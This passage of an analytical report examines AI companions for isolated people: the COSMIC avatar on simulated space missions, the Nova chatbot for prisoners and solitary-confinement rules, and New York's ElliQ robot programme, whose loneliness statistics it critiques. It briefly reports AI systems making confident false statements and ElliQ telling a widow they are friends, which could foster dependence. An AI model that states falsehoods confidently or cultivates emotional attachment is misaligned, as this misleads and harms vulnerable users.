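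√(5.1² + 4.8² − 2 × 0.5 × 5.1 × 4.8) ≈ 5.0.

Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of five, the number of people, gives a standard error of 2.2 points. With so few people, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors, or about 6.2 points, to each side of the mean. The interval for the improvement in loneliness is therefore about −2 to +10 points, where a negative number means that people became lonelier. The same method gives an interval of about −2 to +5 for the fall in stress.

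A higher correlation would narrow the interval. With Russell's year-to-year figure of 0.73, the improvement lies between about −1 and +8. The interval would exclude zero only if the correlation exceeded about 0.81. A correlation that high is possible over two weeks, so the fall may be real, but the pilot cannot distinguish it from chance.

A larger study could settle whether loneliness falls. If 30 people showed the same average change and spread, the interval would run from about 2 to 6 points. But a larger study with the same pre–post design would still leave open why loneliness fell. The second measurement came after the mission, when the volunteers had probably just gone home or were about to, and this might have made them less lonely. Two weeks with like-minded people might also make someone less lonely, even without an avatar to talk to.

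The volunteers' opinions of COSMIC were lukewarm. On a standard software questionnaire with a scale from −3 to +3, they found it easy to understand (1.45) but gave it 0.10 for overall appeal, −0.20 for how stimulating it was and −0.45 for novelty. In other ratings, they found it friendly (4.40) but not especially warm or trustworthy (2.20 each), and more "weird" (3.20) than "human-like" (2.40). Their scores on a separate trust questionnaire were moderately favourable.

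With five raters, one or two strong opinions could move any of these averages, so the values just below zero don't prove that COSMIC is dull. They do fit poorly with the preprint's report of high user engagement, especially since daily sessions were part of the design. On missions lasting two years or more, crews could stop using a companion that people find unexciting after two weeks. But the ratings give little reason to fear that these volunteers were becoming attached to COSMIC.

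### What longer conversations mean

In the conference abstract, Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues report that conversations with COSMIC grew longer over time while volunteers reported feeling less isolated. This finding bears directly on substitution, but they do not give the size of either change.

An optimistic interpretation is that COSMIC became more useful as it learned about its users. By the second week, someone could mention the argument over the water pump without explaining who was involved. The volunteers said its consistent memory helped them manage their emotions and work.

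But conversations would also lengthen if people were becoming dependent on COSMIC. A volunteer who has stopped confiding in crewmates has more to tell it in the evening, and may well feel less isolated while doing so. Crews may also have more free time once they have learned the routines, and people tend to settle into a new habitat over a couple of weeks whatever software they have. Two things that both change steadily during a mission will appear related even if neither affects the other.

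The length of conversations isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, so it would help to know what the extra minutes replaced. Ten more minutes with COSMIC are harmless if a volunteer used to spend them staring at the ceiling, but might not be if they come out of the nightly card game. The researchers could have the crew wear sensors like those at Concordia, which would show whether time with crewmates fell as time with COSMIC rose. They could also switch COSMIC off for two days in the middle of a mission. If a volunteer then takes the argument about the water pump to a crewmate, COSMIC was probably one outlet among several. If the volunteer has nobody else to tell by then, that is a worse sign than long conversations.

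### Thinking alone before talking to a chatbot

The order in which people reflect and talk may also matter. *Towards Intelligent Psycho-Social Support to Augment Behavioral Health Management in Isolated Environments*, Nguyen's 2025 doctoral thesis at MIT, describes a study in which participants wrote a journal alone, reflected only with a chatbot, or reflected alone first and then talked to the chatbot. Those who did both shared more and spent longer on the exercise than those in either other condition.

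Some of that difference may come from having two tasks instead of one. More words and more minutes also do not show that anyone felt better or understood themselves better. Still, reflecting alone first lets the user decide what the problem is before a chatbot offers its own version, an advantage the study did not need to measure. That could matter a good deal to an astronaut who suspects that her crewmates are talking about her.

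Lonelier participants felt less comfortable with the exercise and engaged with it less, but the behavioural benefits were similar for lonely and non-lonely people. Nguyen concludes that designers need to tailor such tools further for isolated people. The finding is also a reason for caution about tests on keen volunteers, since people who sign up for two weeks in a simulated space base may take to a new companion more easily than a lonely crew member would in the second year of a real mission.

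Nguyen also tested whether software could recognise emotions in the journals of people living in a simulated space habitat. Modern language-processing models were better at detecting negative feelings, but simpler methods based on word lists performed about as well overall. Such software could alert crew members to changes in their own writing. It could also report those changes to mission control, so there is good reason to decide who will see the results before anyone starts a journal.

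### What astronauts want from AI

Anderson surveyed the people most likely to live with such systems, sending a questionnaire to 123 members of NASA's astronaut and analog astronaut offices, 25 of whom completed it. Most respondents had taken part in simulated missions, and about 30% had been to space. With so few replies, the percentages have a margin of error of almost 18 points, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer.

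The respondents considered four situations: running life support, doing routine checks, repairing a carbon dioxide filter, and dealing with a hole in the hull. They generally wanted AI to act as an assistant under human supervision, and none preferred a fully autonomous system. Nearly all wanted humans to be able to override it at any time. In some situations, more than 80% wanted it to explain its decisions fully. Everyone wanted to help develop and train the system they would fly with.

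One respondent pointed out that current AI confidently makes false statements, and wrote that a human crewmate who did so would lose their place on the flight early in training. Another wanted crews to use AI as a tool and not "a crutch". Both were thinking mainly of emergencies, where a false answer can kill someone. Mistakes by companion software, such as a wrong memory of what a crewmate said in March, are less dramatic and harder to spot.

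None of the four situations involved companionship, so the survey can't show whether astronauts want a companion. Their wish for control suggests they would want to be able to switch one off and correct what it remembers.

Alexandra Whitmire, a scientist in NASA's Human Research Program, told Loeffler in 2023 that an AI companion might give some astronauts a safe sounding board, but that NASA needed more research before recommending one. She added that it could not replace contact with loved ones or remove the need to keep the crew on good terms.

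## Solitary confinement and a chatbot on prison phones

A prisoner in solitary confinement eats alone and may not know when the isolation will end, whereas a volunteer on a simulated space mission has crewmates to eat with and can usually leave early. Wilkins, in *What Are the Ethics of Strapping VR Headsets on Inmates*, puts the number of people in solitary in the United States at more than 122,000.

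Prison officials impose a prisoner's isolation and could end it, so a chatbot or anything else that makes the isolation easier to bear might also make them more willing to continue it. This problem hardly exists at a polar station like Concordia, where winter cuts off the crew and nobody can end the isolation.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published account of a chatbot programme in a solitary unit. The closest examples are Nova, a chatbot that prisoners in Missouri can phone, and a project that brings virtual reality headsets to men in solitary in California.

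### What solitary confinement does

People in long-term solitary report a great deal of distress. *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (2003) describes psychologist Craig Haney's interviews with 100 randomly chosen men in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, a California prison. Of these men, 91% had anxiety, 70% felt close to a breakdown, and 41% reported hallucinations. But Haney did not interview a matching group from the rest of the prison, and prisons tend to put people in solitary who fight, break rules or can't cope on an ordinary wing, many of whom were already unwell.

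*Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (Kaba, Lewis and colleagues, 2014) compared stays with and without solitary confinement, using medical records from 244,699 stays in New York City's jails between 2010 and early 2013. Only 7.3% of the stays included any solitary confinement, but these accounted for 53.3% of the 2,182 recorded acts of self-harm, more than 14 times as many acts per stay as in the other stays. After the researchers adjusted for serious mental illness, age, ethnicity and length of stay, people who had been in solitary were still about seven times as likely to harm themselves. The two ratios don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference between them suggests that part of the gap is explained by who goes to solitary.

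Some of the remaining gap may have the same explanation, since a diagnosis in a jail file is a crude measure of how troubled someone is. Kaba and colleagues also noted that some prisoners hurt themselves to get out of solitary. Such an act shows how badly the person wanted to leave, but it isn't necessarily a symptom of mental breakdown.

People who have been in solitary also seem more likely to die after release. In *Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release* (2019), Brinkley-Rubinstein, Sivaraman and colleagues followed 229,274 people who left North Carolina's prisons between 2000 and 2015. Those who had spent any time in solitary were 24% more likely to die within a year than those who had not, and 78% more likely to die by suicide. In the first two weeks, they were more than twice as likely to die of an opioid overdose. It is hard to tell whether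 solitary caused the additional deaths. For example, someone with a drug problem is more likely to break prison rules and be put in solitary, and is also more likely to overdose after release whether or not they were put there.

The main evidence on the other side is *A Longitudinal Study of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2013), which repeatedly tested about 250 men in Colorado over a year, some in solitary and some elsewhere in the prison system. The men in solitary had more symptoms than ordinary prisoners at the start, but on average they did not get worse. Critics replied that many had already spent time in punishment cells before their first test, so the damage could have come earlier. Some men in the comparison group had also spent time in isolation during the year, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

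This dispute is unlikely to end soon, because no court would let researchers assign prisoners to solitary at random. The New York results make it hard to believe that isolation has no effect, but none of these studies can measure how much of the harm is due to isolation.

They also can't separate the effects of losing conversation from the effects of everything else that solitary takes away. A man in an isolation cell may also lose daylight, exercise, work, most of his belongings and control over when the light goes off. A chatbot could supply some conversation, and perhaps something to do. If the other losses cause most of the harm, even an excellent chatbot wouldn't prevent most of it.

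### Twenty-two hours and fifteen days

The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and prolonged solitary confinement as more than 15 consecutive days of it. The rules prohibit both prolonged and indefinite solitary confinement. Confinement is indefinite when the prisoner doesn't know when it will end, according to *Essex Paper 3* (2017), from Penal Reform International and the Essex Human Rights Centre. Shorter periods are allowed only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and with independent review. The rules are not a treaty, but courts and inspectors often use them as a standard.

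A prison can therefore comply either by letting the prisoner out of isolation or by providing enough meaningful human contact that the confinement no longer counts as solitary. Neither the UN nor the European standards define "meaningful human contact", as Róisín Mulgrew points out in a text for the prison organisation EuroPris.

*Essex Paper 3* is the usual guide to what "meaningful human contact" means. It reports the views of experts who met to interpret the Mandela Rules. In their reading, contact has to be face to face, without a physical barrier, and long enough for people to respond to each other with some empathy. An officer pushing a food tray through the door does not count, nor do two prisoners shouting to each other through a vent. Staff, outside volunteers, other prisoners, relatives and friends can all provide meaningful contact.

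Under the Council of Europe's *European Prison Rules* (2006, revised 2020), prisons must offer at least two hours of meaningful human contact a day to prisoners separated from others for security or safety. The longer the separation lasts, the more the prison must do to increase their contact with others.

Denmark reserved the right not to comply with the rule. It cited the safety and welfare of staff, and said the rule would take considerable resources, "especially human resources", that its prison service did not have. The same European rules state that a lack of resources can't justify conditions that infringe prisoners' rights. Denmark did not propose using software instead, but another government might for the same reasons. Seeing 30 separated prisoners one by one for two hours each would take 60 hours of people's time every day, while a chatbot could hold all 30 conversations at once.

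The phrase "meaningful human contact" is difficult to apply even after a legislature adopts the idea, as Canada did. In 2019, Canada replaced the segregation units in its federal prisons with "structured intervention units", where prisoners are supposed to get four hours a day outside their cells, including two hours of interaction with other people. The law stops prisons from counting time in the shower as time outside the cell, which they had routinely done before. But in an exchange on openparliament.ca, an MP still asked whether anyone agreed on what the phrase meant, and whether the prisoner's own opinion counted.

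For *Solitary Confinement, Torture, and Canada's Structured Intervention Units* (2021), the criminologists Anthony Doob and Jane Sprott examined the prison service's records. They classified about 28% of stays in the new units as solitary confinement by the UN's definition, and about another 10% as prolonged solitary confinement. The hours of contact are easier to check than its quality, because a log can show that a prisoner spent forty minutes with an officer but not whether they had a conversation.

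A chatbot would produce much better records, including the exact length of every conversation and a transcript full of sympathetic sentences to show an inspector. A prison that struggles to prove it is providing contact would be tempted to use one.

### Could talking to a chatbot count?

The Essex experts' description contains enough separate conditions to test a chatbot against, although they were not writing about chatbots. The table applies these conditions to a current voice assistant on a prison phone or tablet.

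| Condition | Would a chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|
| Face to face | No. An animated face on a screen would not change this. |
| Direct, with no physical barrier | No. The prisoner talks to a device. |
| More than fleeting | Yes, if the prison allows enough time. |
| Not limited to prison routine, investigations or medical need | Yes. The prisoner can choose the subject. |
| An empathetic exchange | Disputed. It can write sympathetic replies, but whether anything feels the sympathy is another matter. |
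| Genuine dialogue | In form, yes. It answers what the prisoner says. |
| Contact with a human being | No. |

A chatbot meets some of these conditions better than the contact many prisoners get. An hour's talk with a chatbot about a daughter's wedding is a richer conversation than a guard's "stand back from the door". But the guard's remark doesn't count as meaningful contact either, so being better than that is no reason for a prison to count the chatbot.

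The Council of Europe's commentary on the European rules accepts the Essex reading, with its face-to-face condition, but adds that contact by telephone, mail or electronic means "may also contribute to meaningful human contact". This addition is about ways of reaching another person, such as a prisoner phoning his sister. A prison's lawyer might cite it to get around the face-to-face condition, since a chatbot is electronic, but a chatbot doesn't connect the prisoner to another person.

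A better argument for counting a chatbot as meaningful contact appeals to the rule's purpose. The Essex experts describe such contact in terms of the interaction and stimulation that people need for their mental health. If a chatbot someday met that need as well as a person did, insisting on a human might look like a technicality, but nobody has shown that a chatbot does, least of all in a cell. The experts also asked prisons to read the rule in good faith, which is hard to square with ignoring the word "human" in "meaningful human contact".

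Suppose a prison keeps a man alone for 24 hours a day and records three hours of chatbot conversation as meaningful contact. Officially, he would spend only 21 hours a day without such contact, so he would no longer be in solitary confinement. The 15-day limit would not apply, and the prison could keep him in otherwise unchanged conditions for months.

A prison could still offer a chatbot without counting it as human contact. The Mandela Rules require prisons to reduce the harm that separation may cause. Penal Reform International and the Essex Human Rights Centre take this to include worthwhile activities in the cell, such as education and recreation, as well as more visits and calls. A chatbot that teaches Spanish or helps with a letter home could reasonably be one of those activities, along with books and a radio. A prisoner who used it would still be in solitary confinement, and the rules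 would still prohibit keeping him there for more than 15 days in a row.

### The European recommendation on AI in prisons

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) deals more directly with AI in prisons and probation. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 9 October 2024. It does not mention chatbots or solitary confinement, and like the prison rules, it is advice to governments without the force of a treaty.

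Several of its provisions would still apply to a chatbot in a cell. Prisons should use AI to assist staff, not replace them, and in ways that preserve good relations between staff and prisoners, which the recommendation describes as instrumental in changing behaviour. AI may help with rehabilitation and prisoners' social contacts, but it should not replace regular face-to-face contact with professionals, and remote medical tools should not replace face-to-face care.

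The wording on families is looser. AI tools for managing appointments and interventions should "facilitate, and not impede or replace entirely" meetings with relatives and professionals. A prison that cut visits from four a month to one could say it had not entirely replaced them, though it would be harder to deny that it had impeded them. Governments wrote this passage with scheduling in mind and would need to tighten it before it could govern a companion chatbot.

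The recommendation also asks prisons to collect only the personal data that a task strictly requires, and to use it only for the purpose for which they collected it. A prison that offers a chatbot for comfort should not then search the transcripts for gang connections. Independent evaluators should check such systems regularly for unintended effects. In a solitary unit, one such effect would be staff spending fewer hours talking to prisoners because the institution uses the chatbot as a substitute.

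### Nova

In The Marshall Project's *My Dad Is in Prison. Here's Why I Built an AI Chatbot*, CJ Jones explains how looking things up for his father led him to build Nova. Jones grew up with his father in prison in Missouri and knew him mostly by phone. His father would call to ask about the progress of a bill in the legislature or about a car someone had mentioned. Jones searched Google for the answers and later pasted the questions into ChatGPT. Eventually he realised that he was "just a pipe" between his father and the program.

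In 2024 Jones connected a chatbot to the messaging system that Securus, a prison communications company, runs on tablets in Missouri. His father could add "Nova" as a contact and write to it as he would to a person. His father took a while to get used to it and wondered whether he had to say please and thank you. Jones later added a phone line and turned the project into a for-profit company, Beyond Bars AI.

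The design reflects what Jones learned from doing the job himself. He couldn't show his father a picture of a car over the phone, so he had to describe it well enough for his father to imagine it. Nova now does the same with pictures it finds.

Jeshua Noel, a writer in Farmington Correctional Center, south of St. Louis, tried the phone version and described it for the Prison Journalism Project. A caller dials 417-ASK-NOVA and gives a name, state and prisoner number to open an account. Each account comes with ten free minutes a month, but Nova doesn't accept collect calls, so the caller also uses his own phone minutes. For $25 a month or $250 a year, someone outside can sponsor an account, which then includes 60 minutes of talk, unlimited messages and a dashboard for the family. If a sponsored prisoner used all 60 minutes and sent no messages, the monthly price would come to about 42 cents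 a minute, plus phone charges.

Noel first asked how tall kangaroos are. His roommate, who was about to go home, asked about administrative jobs, a CV and the cost of living in Kansas City, and planned to practise for an interview the next month. These are sensible uses for people who have spent years without the internet.

When Noel called back, he asked for something more personal. He tends to adjust what he says to the other person's reactions, and sometimes walks away without having said what he meant. He writes that it's hard to discuss such a problem in prison without worrying about who will hear of it. Nova warned him that he had five minutes left and gave advice he found generic but helpful. He valued having something listen without judging him, and admitted that perhaps he had been looking for therapy after all.

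With two minutes left, he asked about bankruptcy, which frightened him. Nova was in the middle of a sentence when his free minutes for the month ran out.

A limit on minutes can end a conversation at a bad time, such as halfway through a discussion of bankruptcy. Worse, an isolated person might spend eight minutes working up to saying that he doesn't want to be alive, and then be cut off. The limit may reduce the company's costs and may even discourage heavy use, but it cuts people off regardless of what they have just said.

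Jones reports a different effect on his own family. He used to flinch a little when his father called, because his father sometimes only wanted him to look something up. Nova answers those questions now, and Jones told The Marshall Project that his father calls because he wants to talk with him. His father tells him stories about his life, and they discuss sport and the news.

The chatbot took over the errands without replacing the two men's conversations. It could easily reduce contact in a different family, where asking "can you look this up?" is a shy father's only excuse for calling. Nova also uses the same phone minutes as calls home, so a prisoner with few minutes has to choose between them.

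Jones's and Noel's stories are first-hand accounts with no measurements. Jones sells the product, and the good outcome he describes is his own father's. Noel had no such stake, but he describes only a few minutes of use. Neither account is about solitary confinement, where a prisoner may not have free access to a phone or tablet. They do show that people in prison ask mostly for practical things when they get the chance.

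### Who else is listening

Noel liked being able to talk without the whole yard finding out. Other prisoners probably won't hear what he told Nova, but prison staff might, because he was using a prison phone.

*The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* (Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 12 former prisoners and five relatives of prisoners in the Puget Sound region of Washington State about prison tablets, kiosks and media players. Participants described constant monitoring. Messages could sit in the mailroom for days because a word had alerted staff, and the sender might never learn whether they had gone out. One participant said nobody asks prisoners for consent: "You give consent by being there."

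The monitoring affected what people said and how they felt about saying it. One man described how the prison had rejected his letters to his wife for being too intimate. Another former prisoner kept censoring their own internet searches after release, unsure whether they were allowed to make them. A participant called the gratitude that prisoners feel for bad devices "technology Stockholm syndrome". If a survey finds that people in prison are pleased with a new chatbot, that may be because they have very little to compare it with.

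The study is limited because Eiger and colleagues recruited participants through advocacy groups and referrals from other participants, interviewed no prison staff, and did not study chatbots. But some of the surveillance it describes does not depend on anyone's impressions. In 2018, a lawsuit accused Securus, whose system carries Nova, of collecting recordings of prisoners' calls, including legally protected calls with lawyers. The company settled. An AI system called Verus monitored 2.5 million calls in one New York county during a year-long pilot and flagged conversations that contained the Spanish word for "lawyer".

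A chatbot could collect far more than a phone tap does, because people tell a patient listener things they would leave out of a call home, and a chatbot asks follow-up questions. Makar (2025), in *The Digital Prison Panopticon*, argues that tablets already let prisons capture people's inner lives as well as their movements, and that the data can be kept after the sentence ends. A prisoner who tells a chatbot about a feud, a relapse or suicidal thoughts might find the conversation used in a disciplinary hearing or included in a parole file. If he suspects this, he will keep to harmless subjects. The chatbot's own standard of conduct should cover what it tells users whose conversations others can read, but a warning would not make those conversations private.

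### Virtual reality at Corcoran

The closest thing to a trial of comforting technology in solitary is a virtual reality programme at Corcoran State Prison in California, run by volunteers from Creative Acts, an arts and social justice organisation. Guards take men from their 6-by-11-foot cells and chain each one to a seat inside a metal cage about the size of a phone booth. The volunteers then fit them with headsets that show scenes such as a rickshaw ride in Thailand or a walk through Paris.

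Creative Acts says that rule violations by people in solitary at Corcoran fell from 735 to 1 after the programme began. Wilkins reports that the state gave no dates for these figures. The fall would be much less impressive if the first figure covers three years and the second covers a month. The organisation also says that the prison has shortened many solitary terms and that the programme helped close one of the four solitary buildings. Closing a building would itself reduce violations, since fewer people would be in solitary to commit them.

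Even if the headsets helped, they were only part of what changed. The men also left their cells, and people from outside the prison came to see them, spoke to them and adjusted the straps. For someone who has spent weeks alone, the visitor could matter more than seeing Paris through a headset. A chatbot on a tablet would not bring a visitor or get anyone out of a cell, so Corcoran's results, whatever their size, are weak evidence of what it would do.

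One participant, Daniel Garcia, said the headsets helped men recognise what set off their reactions to past trauma. A spokesperson for the Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, told Wilkins that such technology can "barely blunt the edge" of the harm, and that introducing it in solitary is not the answer. Creative Acts sees its work as part of ending solitary confinement.

### Relief now, or a cell that is easier to defend

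The argument for giving prisoners in solitary confinement a chatbot is that it could help them now. Campaigners have opposed solitary for decades, and a prisoner may be released or die before they succeed. He can't talk to his family at three in the morning, and a passing guard won't stop to talk. If a conversation with a chatbot gets him through the night, it seems cruel to withhold it because his suffering helps a campaign he never joined. Prisons already allow books in solitary cells, and hardly anyone argues for removing them to keep the public angry about solitary.

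The comparison with books has some merit, but a chatbot talks back, so a prison can present it as company. Officials could tell a judge that nobody in the unit is alone, or tell a legislature that the unit no longer needs two counsellors. They needn't be cynical to do this. A prison governor with six staff vacancies and a tablet in every cell might believe that prisoners are getting more support than before.

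Prisons have used technology in ways that make this worry reasonable. Makar describes how tablets can take over work that officers used to do and reduce in-person visits, and cites a Michigan lawsuit over a jail that had replaced all in-person visits with video calls. In 2011, a UN expert quoted by Penal Reform International and the Essex Human Rights Centre said new technology had made it possible to watch prisoners in solitary confinement closely "with almost no human interaction".

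Corcoran is a small piece of evidence to the contrary. If Creative Acts is right, bringing something humane into the unit gave the prison a reason to send people back to ordinary housing. But Creative Acts wants solitary to end, and its volunteers were there to see the unit. A company selling chatbot minutes to people in solitary would not have that aim, and it would lose customers if the unit closed.

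The chatbot could also harm the prisoner. A man in solitary who believes that the officers are tampering with his food has almost nobody to ask, whereas the suspicious glaciologist at Concordia can check her story by asking the mechanic what he said at dinner. If the chatbot agrees with the prisoner, he may stop eating. If it flatly contradicts him, he may decide that it works for the prison, which might be partly true, depending on who reads the transcripts. Staff could also take it away as a punishment, and a man who had come to rely on it would lose his only source of conversation.

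On the present evidence, the argument for relief justifies a careful trial more than a rollout. Even a trial would be justified only if the prison did not count the chatbot as human contact, kept the 15-day limit, and let outside inspectors compare staff visits, family calls and time out of the cell before and after the chatbot was introduced. If a prison refused those conditions, that would be fairly good evidence that it wanted the chatbot to replace human contact or to justify longer isolation.

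## ElliQ robots in the homes of older New Yorkers

An old person who lives alone usually has more people within reach, such as a neighbour, a care worker or a daughter on the phone, than a prisoner in solitary confinement. An AI companion could strengthen these relationships or replace them. Since 2022, New York State has given hundreds of older residents a talking robot called ElliQ. The state says it reduced loneliness by 95%, but the evidence behind that figure supports a much more modest claim.

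### A robot that speaks first

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, has a touch screen beside a faceless head, about the size of a table lamp, that swivels and lights up. Unlike a smart speaker, it can speak without waiting for a command. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes how the robot uses a camera and microphone to decide when to speak, and the user's interests, habits and earlier responses to decide what to suggest.

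*Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, who has had an ElliQ for about four years. The robot greets him in the morning, asks how he slept and may suggest a workout. He has used it to play online bingo with hundreds of other older people. Relatives and caregivers approved by the user can also send messages and make video calls through the robot.

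Intuition Robotics added generative AI to ElliQ in early 2024, according to *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024). Most published figures predate this change, so they describe a robot with simpler conversation than the current one.

### Who gets one, and what it costs

The New York State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) announced the programme in May 2022, and county offices match the robots with users. According to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023), the county offices assess how lonely and isolated each applicant is and exclude people with dementia. Users also need Wi-Fi and have to speak English, as Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026) notes.

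By September 2023, the agency had placed just over 300 of a planned 834 robots, according to *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023). The company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, later put the number at roughly 900 in a New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* Hoodline, citing the Associated Press, gives about 750 out of 900. The company resets returned robots and sends them to new users, so the number handed out may not match the number in use.

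The programme cost $1.4 million over its first two years. It then became a regular item in the state budget at about $700,000 a year, or nearly $780 for each of 900 robots.

Agencies in Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin, Washington and Maryland have also given ElliQ to older people, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. In March 2026, Intuition Robotics announced that Washington's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, would cover ElliQ with no cap on the number of eligible users. According to the company, New York's programme was still running in August 2026. In October, a medical university in Texas was recruiting older adults for a study of whether ElliQ could help them manage their health at home (UTMB, 2026).

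### What the 95% measures

The best-known figure comes from *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023), a joint press release by the agency and the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics. Taken literally, the title means that users' loneliness fell to a twentieth of its former level.

Other versions of the figure give the share of users who felt some benefit. Greg Olsen, the agency's director, told Fry that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness. In a later agency report quoted by The Star, 95% of users called the robot "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being". Broadbent and colleagues trace the 2023 figure to 107 people who had owned the robot for at least 30 days, so 95% is about 102 people.

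95% of users can become less lonely even if their loneliness falls by much less than 95%. Suppose 20 users average 50 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and six months later 19 of them have dropped by two points and one hasn't changed. Then 95% of the users are less lonely, but their average has only fallen to 48.1. Since the lowest possible score is 20, they have lost 1.9 of the 30 points above the minimum, a reduction of about 6%. A 95% reduction would bring the average down to 21.5, with almost everyone giving the least lonely answer to almost every question.

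Calling the robot "helpful" is an even weaker claim, because people can find it helpful even if their loneliness scores don't fall. A recent widow whose score rises from 50 in January to 54 in June might still call the robot helpful because she thinks she would have been worse without it. She may be right, but her opinion can't show how lonely she would otherwise have been.

WAMC quotes two of the county offices' screening questions, one on how often applicants feel that nobody knows them well and one on how often they feel they have lost all closeness to others. Both are on the UCLA scale, so staff could have measured the change properly by asking them again after six months. Neither the agency nor the company appears to have published a before-and-after comparison.

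The company has not clarified the figure. *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (Intuition Robotics, 2024) repeats the 95% reduction and follows the question "What does that mean exactly?" with statistics on how often people use the robot. Hoodline still reported a reduction of roughly 95% in March 2026.

In a Washington State pilot, such percentages varied widely with the question. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* reports that 95% of participants said they were less lonely, while 43% felt "safer, less lonely and less anxious" because of the robot and its links to family, friends and services. The second question may have asked about more things at once, but the first figure alone gives a more favorable impression of the results.

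### The company's survey

The New York figure probably comes from the questionnaire used in the main published study of ElliQ, since some of the 107 New Yorkers also took part in that study. The questionnaire, the Companion Robot Impact Scale (CoBot-I-7), has seven short questions on topics such as loneliness, health and mood. Intuition Robotics offered it to 278 people in 15 programmes who had used the robot for at least 30 days, and 173 answered.

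Everyone in the survey had a robot, so there was no comparison group. Some accounts still make it sound like a randomised trial. ElliQ's company blog describes "a randomized group of users", and Demaitre reports that the study had "randomized controls". Choosing respondents at random can make a sample more representative, but it doesn't turn a survey into a randomised trial. Elizabeth Broadbent, the lead author, told Demaitre that such a trial would be the next step, with half the participants getting ElliQ and half something else.

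The survey asked people only once, after they had lived with the robot, so there was no earlier measurement to compare with. Of those who answered, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they were less lonely with the robot there. The question was about the robot's company, so someone could agree while being as lonely as ever overall. The manufacturer's blog gives 95.9% for what seems to be the same survey. That figure may also count a milder answer, which raises another of the paper's results, on quality of life, from 74% to 90%.

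Broadbent and colleagues found that people who answered the survey had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. If the robot made none of the 105 people who didn't answer feel less lonely, the share it helped would fall from 80% to about 50% of everyone asked. This worst case is probably too gloomy, but the survey also left out anyone who had given up on the robot within a month.

The company had a stake in the results, and Broadbent told Demaitre that the company itself had mainly run the study. Skuler also co-wrote the paper. The robot asked the questions, and someone who says good morning to ElliQ every day may feel awkward telling it that it hasn't helped.

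Fifty-six percent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the robot helped them connect to other people, which is the most interesting result on the question of substitution. Demaitre presents it as evidence that robots can bring people together instead of replacing human contact. The result is encouraging, but the survey didn't count visits or calls, so it can't show whether contact increased. Someone who made more video calls to a grandson but stopped going to the church lunch could still truthfully agree.

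A more informative study may already exist. Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* (2019) is the registry entry for a study of ElliQ with 54 older people living alone, whose main outcome was the change in their UCLA loneliness scores. The registry lists the study as completed, but Broadbent and colleagues' 2024 paper does not mention any results from it.

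### Thirty interactions a day

Older New Yorkers with an ElliQ robot interact with it on average more than 30 times a day, six days a week, for a total of 23 minutes a day, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers. About half of the use is for companionship and a quarter for health and wellness. WAMC reports 37 interactions a day.

Thirty-seven interactions in 23 minutes would average about 37 seconds each, so most must be brief, perhaps a greeting or a reminder to drink water. ElliQ also starts conversations, so a high count partly reflects how often it does so. An average of 23 minutes would take little time away from other people, though the average could include a few users who talk to ElliQ for hours.

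Heavy use shows that people haven't abandoned the robot, which is an achievement for a device of this kind. But, like the longer conversations with COSMIC at the simulated space base, it could reflect dependence as well as benefit. The developers' measure of a user's "trust" has the same weakness. According to Broadbent and colleagues, they base it on how often, how regularly and how deeply the person talks to the robot. All of these would also increase if the person became dependent on it.

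The company could learn more from the video calls and messages that pass through the robot. If these increased over a year, that would be some evidence that ElliQ was leading users to have more contact with other people. The robot's logs would not include ordinary phone calls and visits, so researchers would also have to ask users about those.

### A fall in the TV room

Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old in Pearl River, New York, lost her husband of 65 years in November 2022. She told Fry that she wondered whether she could have got through the following months without ElliQ. When she fell in her TV room one day, the robot heard her call out and phoned her neighbour, then her daughter, who lived in another state. Elicati was shaken but unhurt.

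The robot was useful in this case because it had people to contact. According to Hoodline, ElliQ does not call emergency services by itself, so it would have given less protection to someone with no neighbour to call, who might also have needed it most.

The robot can also steer a conversation towards other people. Monica Perez, a 66-year-old in Beacon, often used to spend weeks alone in her apartment. One afternoon she told ElliQ that she felt blue because her friends lived so far away, and that she would like to have coffee with them. According to The Star, the robot expressed sympathy, reminded her that she could arrange a video call and suggested that she might plan a visit someday. The newspaper did not report whether she called anyone.

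### When the robot doesn't suit

Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair and lives in a seniors' complex in Elmira, New York, got her ElliQ through a volunteer who visits her. She enjoyed bingo night but preferred the robot to the other players, so one Thursday she skipped bingo to stay in and talk to it. She told WAMC that she would rather be inside with ElliQ than "outside in that bad world out there".

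This is a small, clear case of substitution by the user, since the bingo players were just down the hall. One missed evening does little harm, and Lipham disliked her surroundings before the robot came. But she also said she now wanted to leave her apartment less, which is a more worrying sign.

Lipham loves ElliQ and is fairly sure that it loves her. Skuler told WAMC that he designed ElliQ to make clear that it is a robot and "not your friend". If a user says "I love you", it might answer that this makes its processor overheat. But Elicati recalled it telling her, "I think we're friends now", and then asking to call her Peanut. A joke about its processor is unlikely to counter the effect of being told that ElliQ is a friend.

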